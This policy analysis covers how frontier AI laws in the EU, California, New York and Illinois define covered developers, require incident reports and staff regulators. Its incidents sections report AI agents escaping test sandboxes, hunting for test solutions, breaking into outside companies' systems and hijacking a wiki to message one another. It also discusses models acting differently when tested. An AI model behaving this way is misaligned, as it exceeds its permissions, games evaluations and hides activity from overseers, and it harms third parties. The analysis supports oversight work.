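Ball and Ramakrishnan raise more practical objections. Dangerous traits may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and experts disagree about which traits should cause alarm. A law that applies to developers once they discover a dangerous capability would also give them a reason not to look for one. That would be especially harmful because regulators rely on developers for information.

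This incentive is much weaker if the company already has a duty to test. Capability is therefore a poor way to decide which companies the law covers, but a good way to decide which of those companies need stricter safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for a similar rule when a model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, though they would draft it cautiously.

### Type of use

Laws can also impose duties on particular uses of AI, whatever the model, as the AI Act does for hiring and other high-risk uses. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that apply AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers cannot do it alone. A bank or hospital knows things about its own work that a model developer does not, and it usually already has a regulator.

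But use triggers can apply very broadly. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs, insurance, education and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that its definition of a decision included small steps leading up to the final one. A business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. A narrower definition would avoid that problem but make evasion easier, since a company could claim that a person made the decision and the AI only gave advice.

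For frontier risks, duties on users also come too late. If a model learned during training to deceive people, the businesses that later use it will rarely be able to detect this, and it may deceive them too.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier rules to companies because some of the risks they have in mind do not come from any one model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method from a foreign government, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also combine a powerful agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons with a weaker model that has it.

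Regulating the company also avoids arguments about when a modified model counts as a new one. A developer could report at regular intervals what new capabilities and dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with American financial regulation, in which regulators supervise banks as institutions because one failed internal process can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators approve drugs individually, by contrast, because a drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

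Their sample trigger would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They expect such a trigger to need revising less often than one based on models, because the leading companies change more slowly than their products. It would also spare start-ups and let a small regulator concentrate on a few firms.

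Most American proposals use revenue instead. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft released in Congress in 2026, reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also exempts developers with $50 million or less from the frontier rules altogether. Revenue is easy to check, but a start-up could spend billions of its investors' money on a frontier model before it sold anything, so research spending is the better measure.

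Companies could try to avoid either trigger by splitting into smaller legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice among so few firms. This seems right. California's statute, for example, counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates.

They concede that they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities will spread to smaller developers. If the cost of a given capability keeps falling, a company well below any spending threshold will eventually be able to train a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Company-based rules might then be inadequate, they acknowledge, but they still think the largest developers would need separate rules because new kinds of risk would appear there first.

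| Trigger | Who can verify it | When it applies | How companies avoid it | How fast it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, or a regulator with its training records | Before or during training | Efficient methods, smaller models, favourable counting | Within months |
| Measured capability | The developer and expert testers | Once a model is ready to test | Weak testing, or none | Tests age within months |
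| Type of use | Regulators of each industry | At deployment | Claiming that a person made the decision | Slowly, but new uses escape |
| Company revenue | Auditors and tax authorities | After sales grow | Splitting the company | Over years |
| Company research spending | Auditors | Before or during training | Splitting the company, relabelling costs | Over years |

A law could both cover large developers based on their research spending and let the regulator designate smaller ones whose models prove dangerous. Michigan's HB 4668 takes another approach to cheap models. It would cover a model that cost over $5 million in compute if its developer had spent over $100 million on computing for models in the previous year. CSIS thinks the drafters had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a powerful Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million to train.

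### Who the three state statutes cover

California, New York and Illinois base their rules on both training compute and company size. Under definitions the three states largely share, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its maker is a frontier developer, and a "large" one if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Frontier developers must publish information about new models and report serious incidents. Only large ones must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and, in Illinois, pay for outside audits.

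IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that New York's law originally differed markedly from California's, including in its definitions, until an amendment signed in March 2026 brought them into line. California had already narrowed its bill to win over opponents. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

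Outsiders cannot easily tell which models are above the line. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. It listed about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26, where the EU's heavier duties apply but the state laws do not. All three models above the state line came out in 2025. Either newer models used less training compute, or their developers have not published enough for anyone to estimate it.

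LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test. In separate recommendations to California, LawAI notes that it is impossible to tell from public data whether the model mainly responsible was trained with more than 10^26 operations. It therefore proposes that frontier developers report incidents involving any of their foundation models, including unreleased ones. The threshold would still determine which companies the law covers, but a covered company would have to report an incident even if the model involved fell below it.

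AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory disclosure is the best place to begin, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. If so, states can cover more companies, because an unnecessary report burdens a company far less than an unnecessary restriction. A high threshold is easier to justify when the duty is expensive, as with the Illinois audits.

The AI Act has its own gap for older models. Developers that put a model on the EU market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

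### Models that stay inside the company

Developers can use their best models months before the public can. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before release, and cites a METR finding from early 2026 that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Some companies use these models to help build the next generation, so a fault in one could spread to its successors.

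California's law covers models based on their training, whether or not they are released. It also expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from their own use of frontier models. It is less clear whether Europe's AI Act covers unreleased models, because the Act follows the pattern of product-safety law, in which duties usually begin when a company supplies a product to others.

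The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model combined with the software and tools that make it usable. It applies to a system when a company places it on the market or "puts it into service", which includes the company's own use. For a general-purpose model, the act mentions only placing on the market. It also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Read literally, these provisions exclude a model that never leaves the company.

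Pistillo proposes an alternative to the literal reading. A model normally has to be part of a system with access to code and other tools to do useful work inside a company. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the act's preamble, says that a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into one of the developer's own systems and puts that system into service. The act's duties for models would then apply.

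The same recital, however, contains an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could also invoke the act's exemptions for scientific research and for testing before deployment. Apollo Research reads the testing exemption as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, the exemption would end when staff began to use the model for ordinary work. Even then, the act might not cover use at an American headquarters unless staff in Europe used the system or its output.

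Whether the law should cover models before their release became an urgent question in 2026, when models from several developers escaped their tests and reached outside computers. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the European Commission's position that duties for advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its large pretraining run. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts had not agreed on how far the AI Office could use its powers before a model's release, because the AI Act is product legislation.

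The two positions are partly compatible. LawAI notes that some scholars think a developer that plans to put a model on the EU market must comply from the start of development, although the AI Office cannot enforce this duty until the launch. But this reading does not cover models that the developer never plans to sell. OpenAI said it did not intend to release the main model in the July incident.

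The Commission's reading is therefore persuasive for products on their way to market but much weaker for models that will only ever be used internally. Until a court rules on the question, a developer can argue that the act does not cover its most powerful model. An amendment that made training or internal use enough to trigger the act would remove the doubt.

### Open-weight models

Legal duties for an open-weight model have to take effect before the developer publishes its parameters, or weights, because nobody can recall the copies. The law can impose these duties in time if they depend on the model's training, but duties that depend on harmful use apply only once copies are already in circulation.

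Compute thresholds are least reliable here. In the earlier example, a developer could match a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations about eight months later while staying below the state threshold. It could then publish the weights without being subject to any of the three states' frontier-model duties. A power to designate smaller models would help only if the regulator learned of the danger before publication.

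Other people can also modify a published model, for example by training it further to remove its safeguards. CSIS notes that the AI Act places only light transparency duties on those who do this. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by covering expensive modified versions and requiring developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled. The newer state bills dropped the shutdown duty, which would not have applied to copies on other people's computers.

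Independent researchers can study an open-weight model without its developer's permission, so stopping publication altogether would limit their research. The law could instead require testing first and restrict publication only if the results show a serious danger.

For models already in circulation, the law has to focus on the people who use them and those they might harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider strict limits on possessing powerful models, but warn that these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

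### Developers abroad

The simplest way to reach a foreign developer is to make compliance a condition of doing business. The AI Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. This gives Europe leverage over companies that want European customers, but much less over a developer that publishes its weights elsewhere and earns nothing in Europe, because users can download the model anyway. A US state would have similar trouble collecting a fine from a developer with no assets in the country.

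Export rules, by contrast, apply to domestic companies. The American order of June 2026 required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models, even through the company's own servers. But US export rules generally exclude published technology, which limits their use against open-weight models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work once a model's weights are public, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

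These rules do not govern how a foreign developer trains or tests its models. A government can try to limit the developer's access to advanced chips, which may slow it down, but falling compute requirements will weaken this control just as they weaken compute thresholds. A government that wants to impose safety duties on a developer with no business in its territory has to rely on the developer's home country, either through an agreement or because that country has adopted similar rules.

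## Giving the regulator sight of what developers do

A law can cover the right developers and still fail because the regulator does not know what they are doing. In 2026, AI agents from three leading developers got into outside computer systems or took over a website without permission. (An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little human supervision.) The companies told the European Commission about some of these incidents, but two others became public only because independent researchers traced them.

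A regulator can learn what developers do from published safety frameworks, incident reports, formal requests for documents, whistleblowers, outside tests and on-site inspections. These are listed from most to least dependent on the developer's good faith.

### Published safety frameworks

The mildest duty requires a developer to describe its own precautions. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models write a framework for managing severe risks and give it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. They also send the office a report on each new model before releasing it. California requires large developers to publish plans that serve the same purpose, and to publish and explain any material change within 30 days. New York and Illinois have similar rules.

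Outsiders can learn from these documents what a company has promised, and California's law forbids misleading statements about whether the company is keeping those promises. An early dispute showed how hard it is to check whether a company is doing so. In February 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people or hiding their abilities. The group said the model had reached the high-risk level and the safeguards were missing. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

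OpenAI had written the promise and was also the main authority on what it meant. The Midas Project could compare one OpenAI document with another, but it could not see which safeguards were running. A framework also does not cover dangers that the developer has not thought of.

### Incident reports

The regulator can use incident reports to learn what has already gone wrong. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had made these reports mandatory for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California began requiring them in January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027.

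The AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable general-purpose models, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The act sets no deadline in days for these models, but the code of practice does.

| Rule | What happened | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|---|
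| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York | Safety incident | 72 hours |

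The deadlines in the code run from the moment the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must then send the AI Office an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes as an early warning system. Because of the postponement, this duty will not apply before December 2027.

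Most of these duties depend on harm. The act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law (DLA Piper, 2025). Companies have complained that many of the terms are vague. California's narrower definition covers injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that broke into a company's systems but damaged nothing could fall outside California's definition.

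### The incidents of 2026

The best-known incident took place in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with safeguards deliberately reduced. The models escaped an environment that should have isolated them from the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), they were looking for the solutions to the test they were taking. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July.

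A week later, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, called this the first documented case of an agent escaping a test and attacking another company's working systems, but it was not the first. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The earliest case dated from April, so Anthropic had apparently missed it for about three months.

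In May, the maintainers of RubyGems, a public library of software packages, suspended new registrations because of what looked like a large malicious attack, but they did not know who was behind it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, describes how three researchers connected it to OpenAI in September. Many of the packages contained the letters "oai", and their behaviour resembled that of agents OpenAI had already acknowledged were its own. OpenAI says its agents used the library for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

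The agents OpenAI had acknowledged were those in another case from the spring. They had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Soares reports that on 18 September, Google said a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

| Incident | When it happened | Public disclosure | When the Commission knew | First known legal step |
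|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 30 July, by Anthropic | Before 30 July | Information requests, 24 August |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | May (noticed 12 May) | 11 September, by researchers | By 18 September, without a formal report | None announced |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Spring | Early September, by researchers; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | By 7 September | None announced |
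| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July | 21 July, by OpenAI | Before 21 July | Information requests, 24 August |
| Google: three companies | Not public | 18 September, by Google | Not public | None announced |

Accounts conflict on when the Commission learned of two of these incidents. Gao (2026), in the Yicai article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports a complaint by Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. But Commission officials, who were in a better position to know, told Reuters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before going public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

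Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed receiving a report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published eleven days later, says OpenAI did not report the case. A named official's confirmation is stronger evidence, but Regnier would not say when OpenAI had filed. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported promptly or only after the researchers had published.

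There is less doubt about RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. Euractiv describes this as a failure to make a report the act requires. It also notes that the act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported, and suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. If so, the company reported an undeniable break-in but not the RubyGems incident, where it disputed the harm.

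The Hugging Face report may have been partly due to chance. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Because it is unclear whether the act covers unreleased models, the developer's own description of a model matters. In July, OpenAI attributed the breach to a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship, and a more capable "pre-release" model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributed it mainly to an "internal-only research model". The second description makes it easier to argue that the act did not apply.

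American law offered even less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events.

A reporting duty also cannot make a developer report what it does not know. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. About four months passed between the RubyGems attack and the researchers' report. At the current rate of progress, the length of task the best models can complete more than doubles in that time.

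### Formal requests for information

Article 91 of the AI Act allows the Commission to demand documents and information from any developer of a general-purpose model. The Commission sets a deadline in each request. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the basis for all other enforcement, because without reliable information the AI Office cannot judge whether a developer is complying. Refusing a request or giving misleading answers is an offence in itself.

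Before August 2026, the AI Office relied on informal meetings with developers, which the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission still prefers to try these first. They are quick and avoid legal disputes, but a company can choose what to bring up.

The AI Office almost certainly made its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. News reports have dated them anywhere from late August to mid-October, but the stories from September and October report later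 remarks about the requests.

The Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to a Commission spokesman cited in Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Some reports mention only a few leading developers, probably because the questions differed. Mätzler writes that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. The Commission asked them how they protected their models against security threats, whether they allowed independent testing and how they monitored models after release. It separately pressed companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Some leading developers may not have received the security questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*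 (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, the Commission left out companies with which it had already held close discussions.

The Commission did not name the recipients in August, but Euronews reported in October that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that story, says the AI Office wrote to the two companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen described the same subjects as in August, so these were probably the same requests, though the office may have sent a second set. Neither the Commission nor the companies have published the answers.

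The AI Office sent its questions 22 days after it gained the power to do so and 34 days after OpenAI's disclosure, which is fast for a public authority. But a regulator has to know what to ask. The office sent the questions 18 days before researchers linked OpenAI to RubyGems, and nothing suggests that the answers revealed the case. State law is less useful here. California's Attorney General can demand documents in an investigation, but usually needs to suspect a violation first.

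### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell a regulator what to ask developers. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with developers, along with a complaint form for the public and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. The EU's general whistleblower directive, which also covers breaches of the AI Act, protects whistleblowers from retaliation. An organisation that receives an internal report has seven days to acknowledge it and three months to say what it has done in response.

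California prohibits retaliation against employees who disclose a serious danger or a breach of its frontier AI law. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who reports a monthly update. Illinois's protections have not yet taken effect.

Such a channel is most useful when people inside a company know about a problem and the company keeps quiet. This seems to have happened with the wiki, because Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks before saying anything. The channel could also have helped before the Hugging Face break-in, if an employee had thought the warning signs alarming enough to report.

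But employees cannot report what nobody has noticed, as with Anthropic's incident in April. The Californian protections also cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who comes across the same evidence may not qualify. The European channel accepts reports from anywhere, but European employment protection will probably do little for someone who works in San Francisco.

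### Tests with access to the model

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when documents are not enough or when its scientific panel issues a formal alert. As Lawfare explains, the Office can demand source code and access through the developer's servers or by other technical means. The act sets no deadline for granting access, so the Commission sets one in each request.

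Before August 2026, the regulator's access to models depended on developers' goodwill. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes how OpenAI offered access while Anthropic remained under pressure to share Claude Mythos, whose cyber capabilities had alarmed European officials. According to The Next Web, the EU asked for months before Anthropic agreed in June. If access is voluntary and companies can be slow to grant it, the regulator learns least about the companies that most need watching.

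California's statute contains no comparable power and relies on what the developer chooses to test. The audits in Illinois will check whether a company complies with its own framework, rather than test the model.

Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a clean result is weak evidence that it does not, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Developers and outside testers often read a model's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem, to see what it is trying to do, but this method is becoming less reliable. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* notes that many leading researchers consider it fragile, and argues that companies should rely on it more cautiously than the policy debate suggests.

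Rare behaviour is also hard to catch, even if the model does nothing to hide it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access in six, or about one in 23,500. If each run carries that risk independently, the chance of seeing at least one case in n runs is 1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^n. A tester who watched 1,000 runs would have about a 4 per cent chance of seeing one, and would need about 70,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. Real runs are not independent, and four of the six affected the same organisation, so these figures are rough, but a few hundred clean runs are clearly very weak evidence that a model does not behave this way.

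A regulator can use a test result that reveals a danger to justify a restriction in court, especially if others can reproduce the result. But a law that treated a clean result as proof of safety would give developers a defence that the evidence does not support.

### Inspection on site

An inspector on a developer's premises could compare the developer's reports with its records, which would help most when the reports leave something out. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models provide for access to documents and to the model, but do not mention entering premises.

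The EU AI Act may let the AI Office inspect some developers without notice. If a company builds an AI system on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the act gives the AI Office the powers of a product-safety authority over that system, and EU product law allows such authorities to make unannounced inspections. Nobody has tested how far these powers would extend to an AI developer, and European officials could not enter an office in California without American consent. The frontier AI laws of California and New York do not set up routine inspections.

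The EU does inspect technology companies under other laws. In December 2025, officials investigating foreign subsidies carried out an unannounced four-day inspection in Ireland of the company behind the shopping platform Temu. Patašiūtė and Prakapavičius (2026) report that the Commission later accused the company of failing to hand over information about its management, IT systems and business records. Even on site, then, inspectors depend partly on the company's staff for information. At an AI developer, they would also need to know which of many millions of records to look at.

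### Agents and continuous reporting

Frameworks, model reports and most tests describe a model before its release. That suits a product whose behaviour stays much the same afterwards. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act is implicitly designed for such a product. The Act treats a system as having clear boundaries and a fairly stable risk, and divides responsibility neatly between the companies that build it and those that use it. Agents fit those assumptions poorly because they plan, use outside tools and adapt over a long series of actions.

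Anthropic had Claude run a small vending-machine shop in its office. The shop lost money because Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who asked. Months later, with better models and oversight tools, it did much better. The same system then moved to the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An accurate safety report on the improved version at Anthropic's office would still have given the newspaper little idea of what to expect.

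Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that occasional oversight does not give regulators the tools to supervise agents or intervene in what they do. The alternative is for developers to report continuously, or at least at short intervals. In California's modest version of this, large developers send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The EU code requires developers to keep their model reports up to date. Neither gives the regulator a running count of what agents have done.

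A pre-release report arrives in time to stop a release, but it has to rely on predictions of how the system will behave. Continuous reports record actual behaviour, though some harm may already have happened by the time they arrive. Unlike incident reports, they don't depend on the developer noticing a problem and deciding that it is serious enough to report. But a constant stream of data could make the important cases hard to find, and a regulator with few staff would struggle to read it.

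A workable compromise would be to require developers to search the records of their agents' activity every month and report the result, even if they find nothing. Anthropic made such a search in July and found three incidents. If the company had searched every month, it might have found the April case within weeks. The duty would also have made OpenAI's silence over RubyGems harder to explain. Willison points out that OpenAI either failed to find the incident in its own records or found it and did not tell the maintainers. If it had found the incident and left it out of a required monthly report, it would clearly have broken the law.

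### Trade secrets, security and burden

All of this information is valuable to competitors, so a developer may reasonably fear that source code or unpublished research results will leak if it gives them to officials. Article 78 of the AI Act partly addresses this fear by requiring authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. California lets companies remove trade secrets from the documents they publish and exempts incident reports from public-records requests. These rules stop officials from publishing secrets but do not prevent theft.

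Security is therefore the more serious objection. An authority that stored descriptions of unfixed weaknesses, or copies of unreleased models, would be an obvious target for foreign spies. But a regulator rarely needs to hold a model. Testers can work on the developer's own servers, and inspectors can read sensitive records on the premises and take away only their conclusions. Developers can also leave the technical details out of a first incident report and state what happened, whom it affected and whether it has stopped.

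Developers also worry about the work involved. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* asks for a pragmatic and proportionate approach with flexible rules. One incident could require reports within 72 hours in New York, five days in Europe and 15 days in California, each under different definitions. Governments could reduce the work by accepting a single form. The European Commission has published a template and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The forms are a small burden for companies that can afford to train frontier models. The regulator may face a larger one if nervous lawyers report everything.

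OpenAI's best argument is that the rules are unclear. After confirming the wiki incident, it said the AI community did not "yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment", according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026). Misalignment here means a model acting against its developer's intentions. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* supports this argument, reporting that the case fits neither the security breaches nor the serious harms in the EU code. OpenAI published its own reporting framework on 16 September and disclosed further cases with it.

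A company can fill the gap for itself through its own framework, for as long as it chooses to. Lawmakers could fill it for every company by requiring a report whenever an agent enters a system without permission, even if it does no damage. That rule would cover the Hugging Face, Anthropic and Google incidents, including any that involved unreleased models if the law applied to such models. Covering the wiki incident would require a broader rule, such as one that also required a report when agents set up a communication channel their developer had not approved.

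## Staffing the regulator and using outside auditors

A regulator cannot use its legal powers without people who understand the models, computers to test them on and money for both. After the AI Office sent questions to more than 30 companies in August 2026, its staff had to read the answers, notice what was missing and decide what to ask next. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people that July, according to Stan.

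### The people and money available

The AI Office as a whole had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on other things, such as promoting the use of AI in European industry. The office also buys expertise, and in 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about 9 million euros' worth of technical help with evaluating dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

National authorities are further behind. They will enforce most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, and each country had until 2 August 2025 to name a single point of contact. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 had notified the Commission of one, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's think tank that Gao cites.

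Britain has the strongest testing team, the UK AI Security Institute, which in 2025 had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding. It tests models before release with the developers' agreement, but no statute requires them to agree.

CAISI, the American testing centre, lacks both staff and power. Congress gave its predecessor $10 million in 2024. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) calls it "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its last director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The president's June executive order on AI directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to design classified tests of models' hacking abilities.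 It did not mention CAISI, which had also had to take down an announcement of new testing agreements with developers, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026).

A bill that the House Science Committee advanced in June would put the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). This would make the centre harder for a president to sideline. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that rebuilding the government's expertise has to start now.

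A bigger budget alone will not bring in the right people quickly, because developers pay much more. American civil servants can normally earn just under $200,000 a year at most, and the British institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000. Leading developers pay experienced researchers several times that, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth $100 million or more. Some people will take a large pay cut to do public work, particularly early in their careers, but a regulator that relies on them will keep losing staff just as they become useful.

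### How many models can 36 people test?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta together released more than 20 major models and upgrades in 2025. If they now release 30 a year, and ten people need four weeks to evaluate each one properly, evaluating them all would take roughly 1,200 staff-weeks a year.

Someone who works 44 weeks a year might spend half of that time testing and the rest on incidents, legal work and building the tests. On those assumptions, 36 people supply 792 staff-weeks of testing a year (36 × 44 × 0.5), enough for about 20 of the 30 models.

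For other workloads, the number of staff needed is the number of releases times the staff-weeks each one requires, divided by 22.

| Releases a year | Staff needed at 20 staff-weeks each | At 40 staff-weeks | At 80 staff-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14 | 27 | 55 |
| 30 | 27 | 55 | 109 |
| 60 | 55 | 109 | 218 |

The 40 staff-weeks are a guess. Rerunning a set of automated tests on a slightly improved model may take a few days, while a laboratory study of whether a model helps novices handle viruses takes months. Still, most plausible staffing estimates are in the tens or low hundreds of people, which any large government could afford.

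The yearly totals understate the problem because testing has deadlines. If 30 releases fell at random through the year and each needed four weeks of testing, a regulator would have 2.3 models to test at once on average, but three or more about 40 per cent of the time. Even a unit that could run four evaluations at once would fall behind about 8 per cent of the time. Real releases probably cluster more, since developers like to answer a rival's launch with one of their own.

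If a regulator doesn't finish testing a model on time, the law can either let the developer release it anyway or make the developer wait. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation that would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI could not block a release and that developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up. Making developers wait would protect the public better, but a staff shortage would then delay the whole industry, and the agency would come under heavy pressure to approve models without adequate testing.

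The AI Office has an easier task than this, because the AI Act makes developers test their own models and lets the office choose which results to check. If developers cannot predict which models the office will pick, checking one in three may keep them fairly honest. But models with new abilities most need checking, and they also take the longest to test.

### Inspectors on the premises

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has solved part of this problem by stationing resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. It has done this since the late 1970s, normally with at least two inspectors at each site. They have offices there, can go almost anywhere without notice and see problems as they arise. By law, the industry pays for most of the NRC's budget through fees, but the companies don't choose their inspectors. The NRC also normally limits inspectors to seven years at one plant so that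 they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

Copying this for AI would be cheap, since two inspectors at each of the five largest American developers would be only ten people. The draft SAFE AI Act would similarly place government evaluators inside AI companies. Such inspectors could have asked in the spring of 2026 why agents were leaving their test environments, without waiting for the company to decide the matter was reportable.

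However, they would have few precise limits to check against. A nuclear inspector can compare a plant's readings with the limits its licence sets on temperatures, pressures and equipment. For AI, Khan notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. An inspector without a standard can still report that something looks wrong, but the company can easily dispute it.

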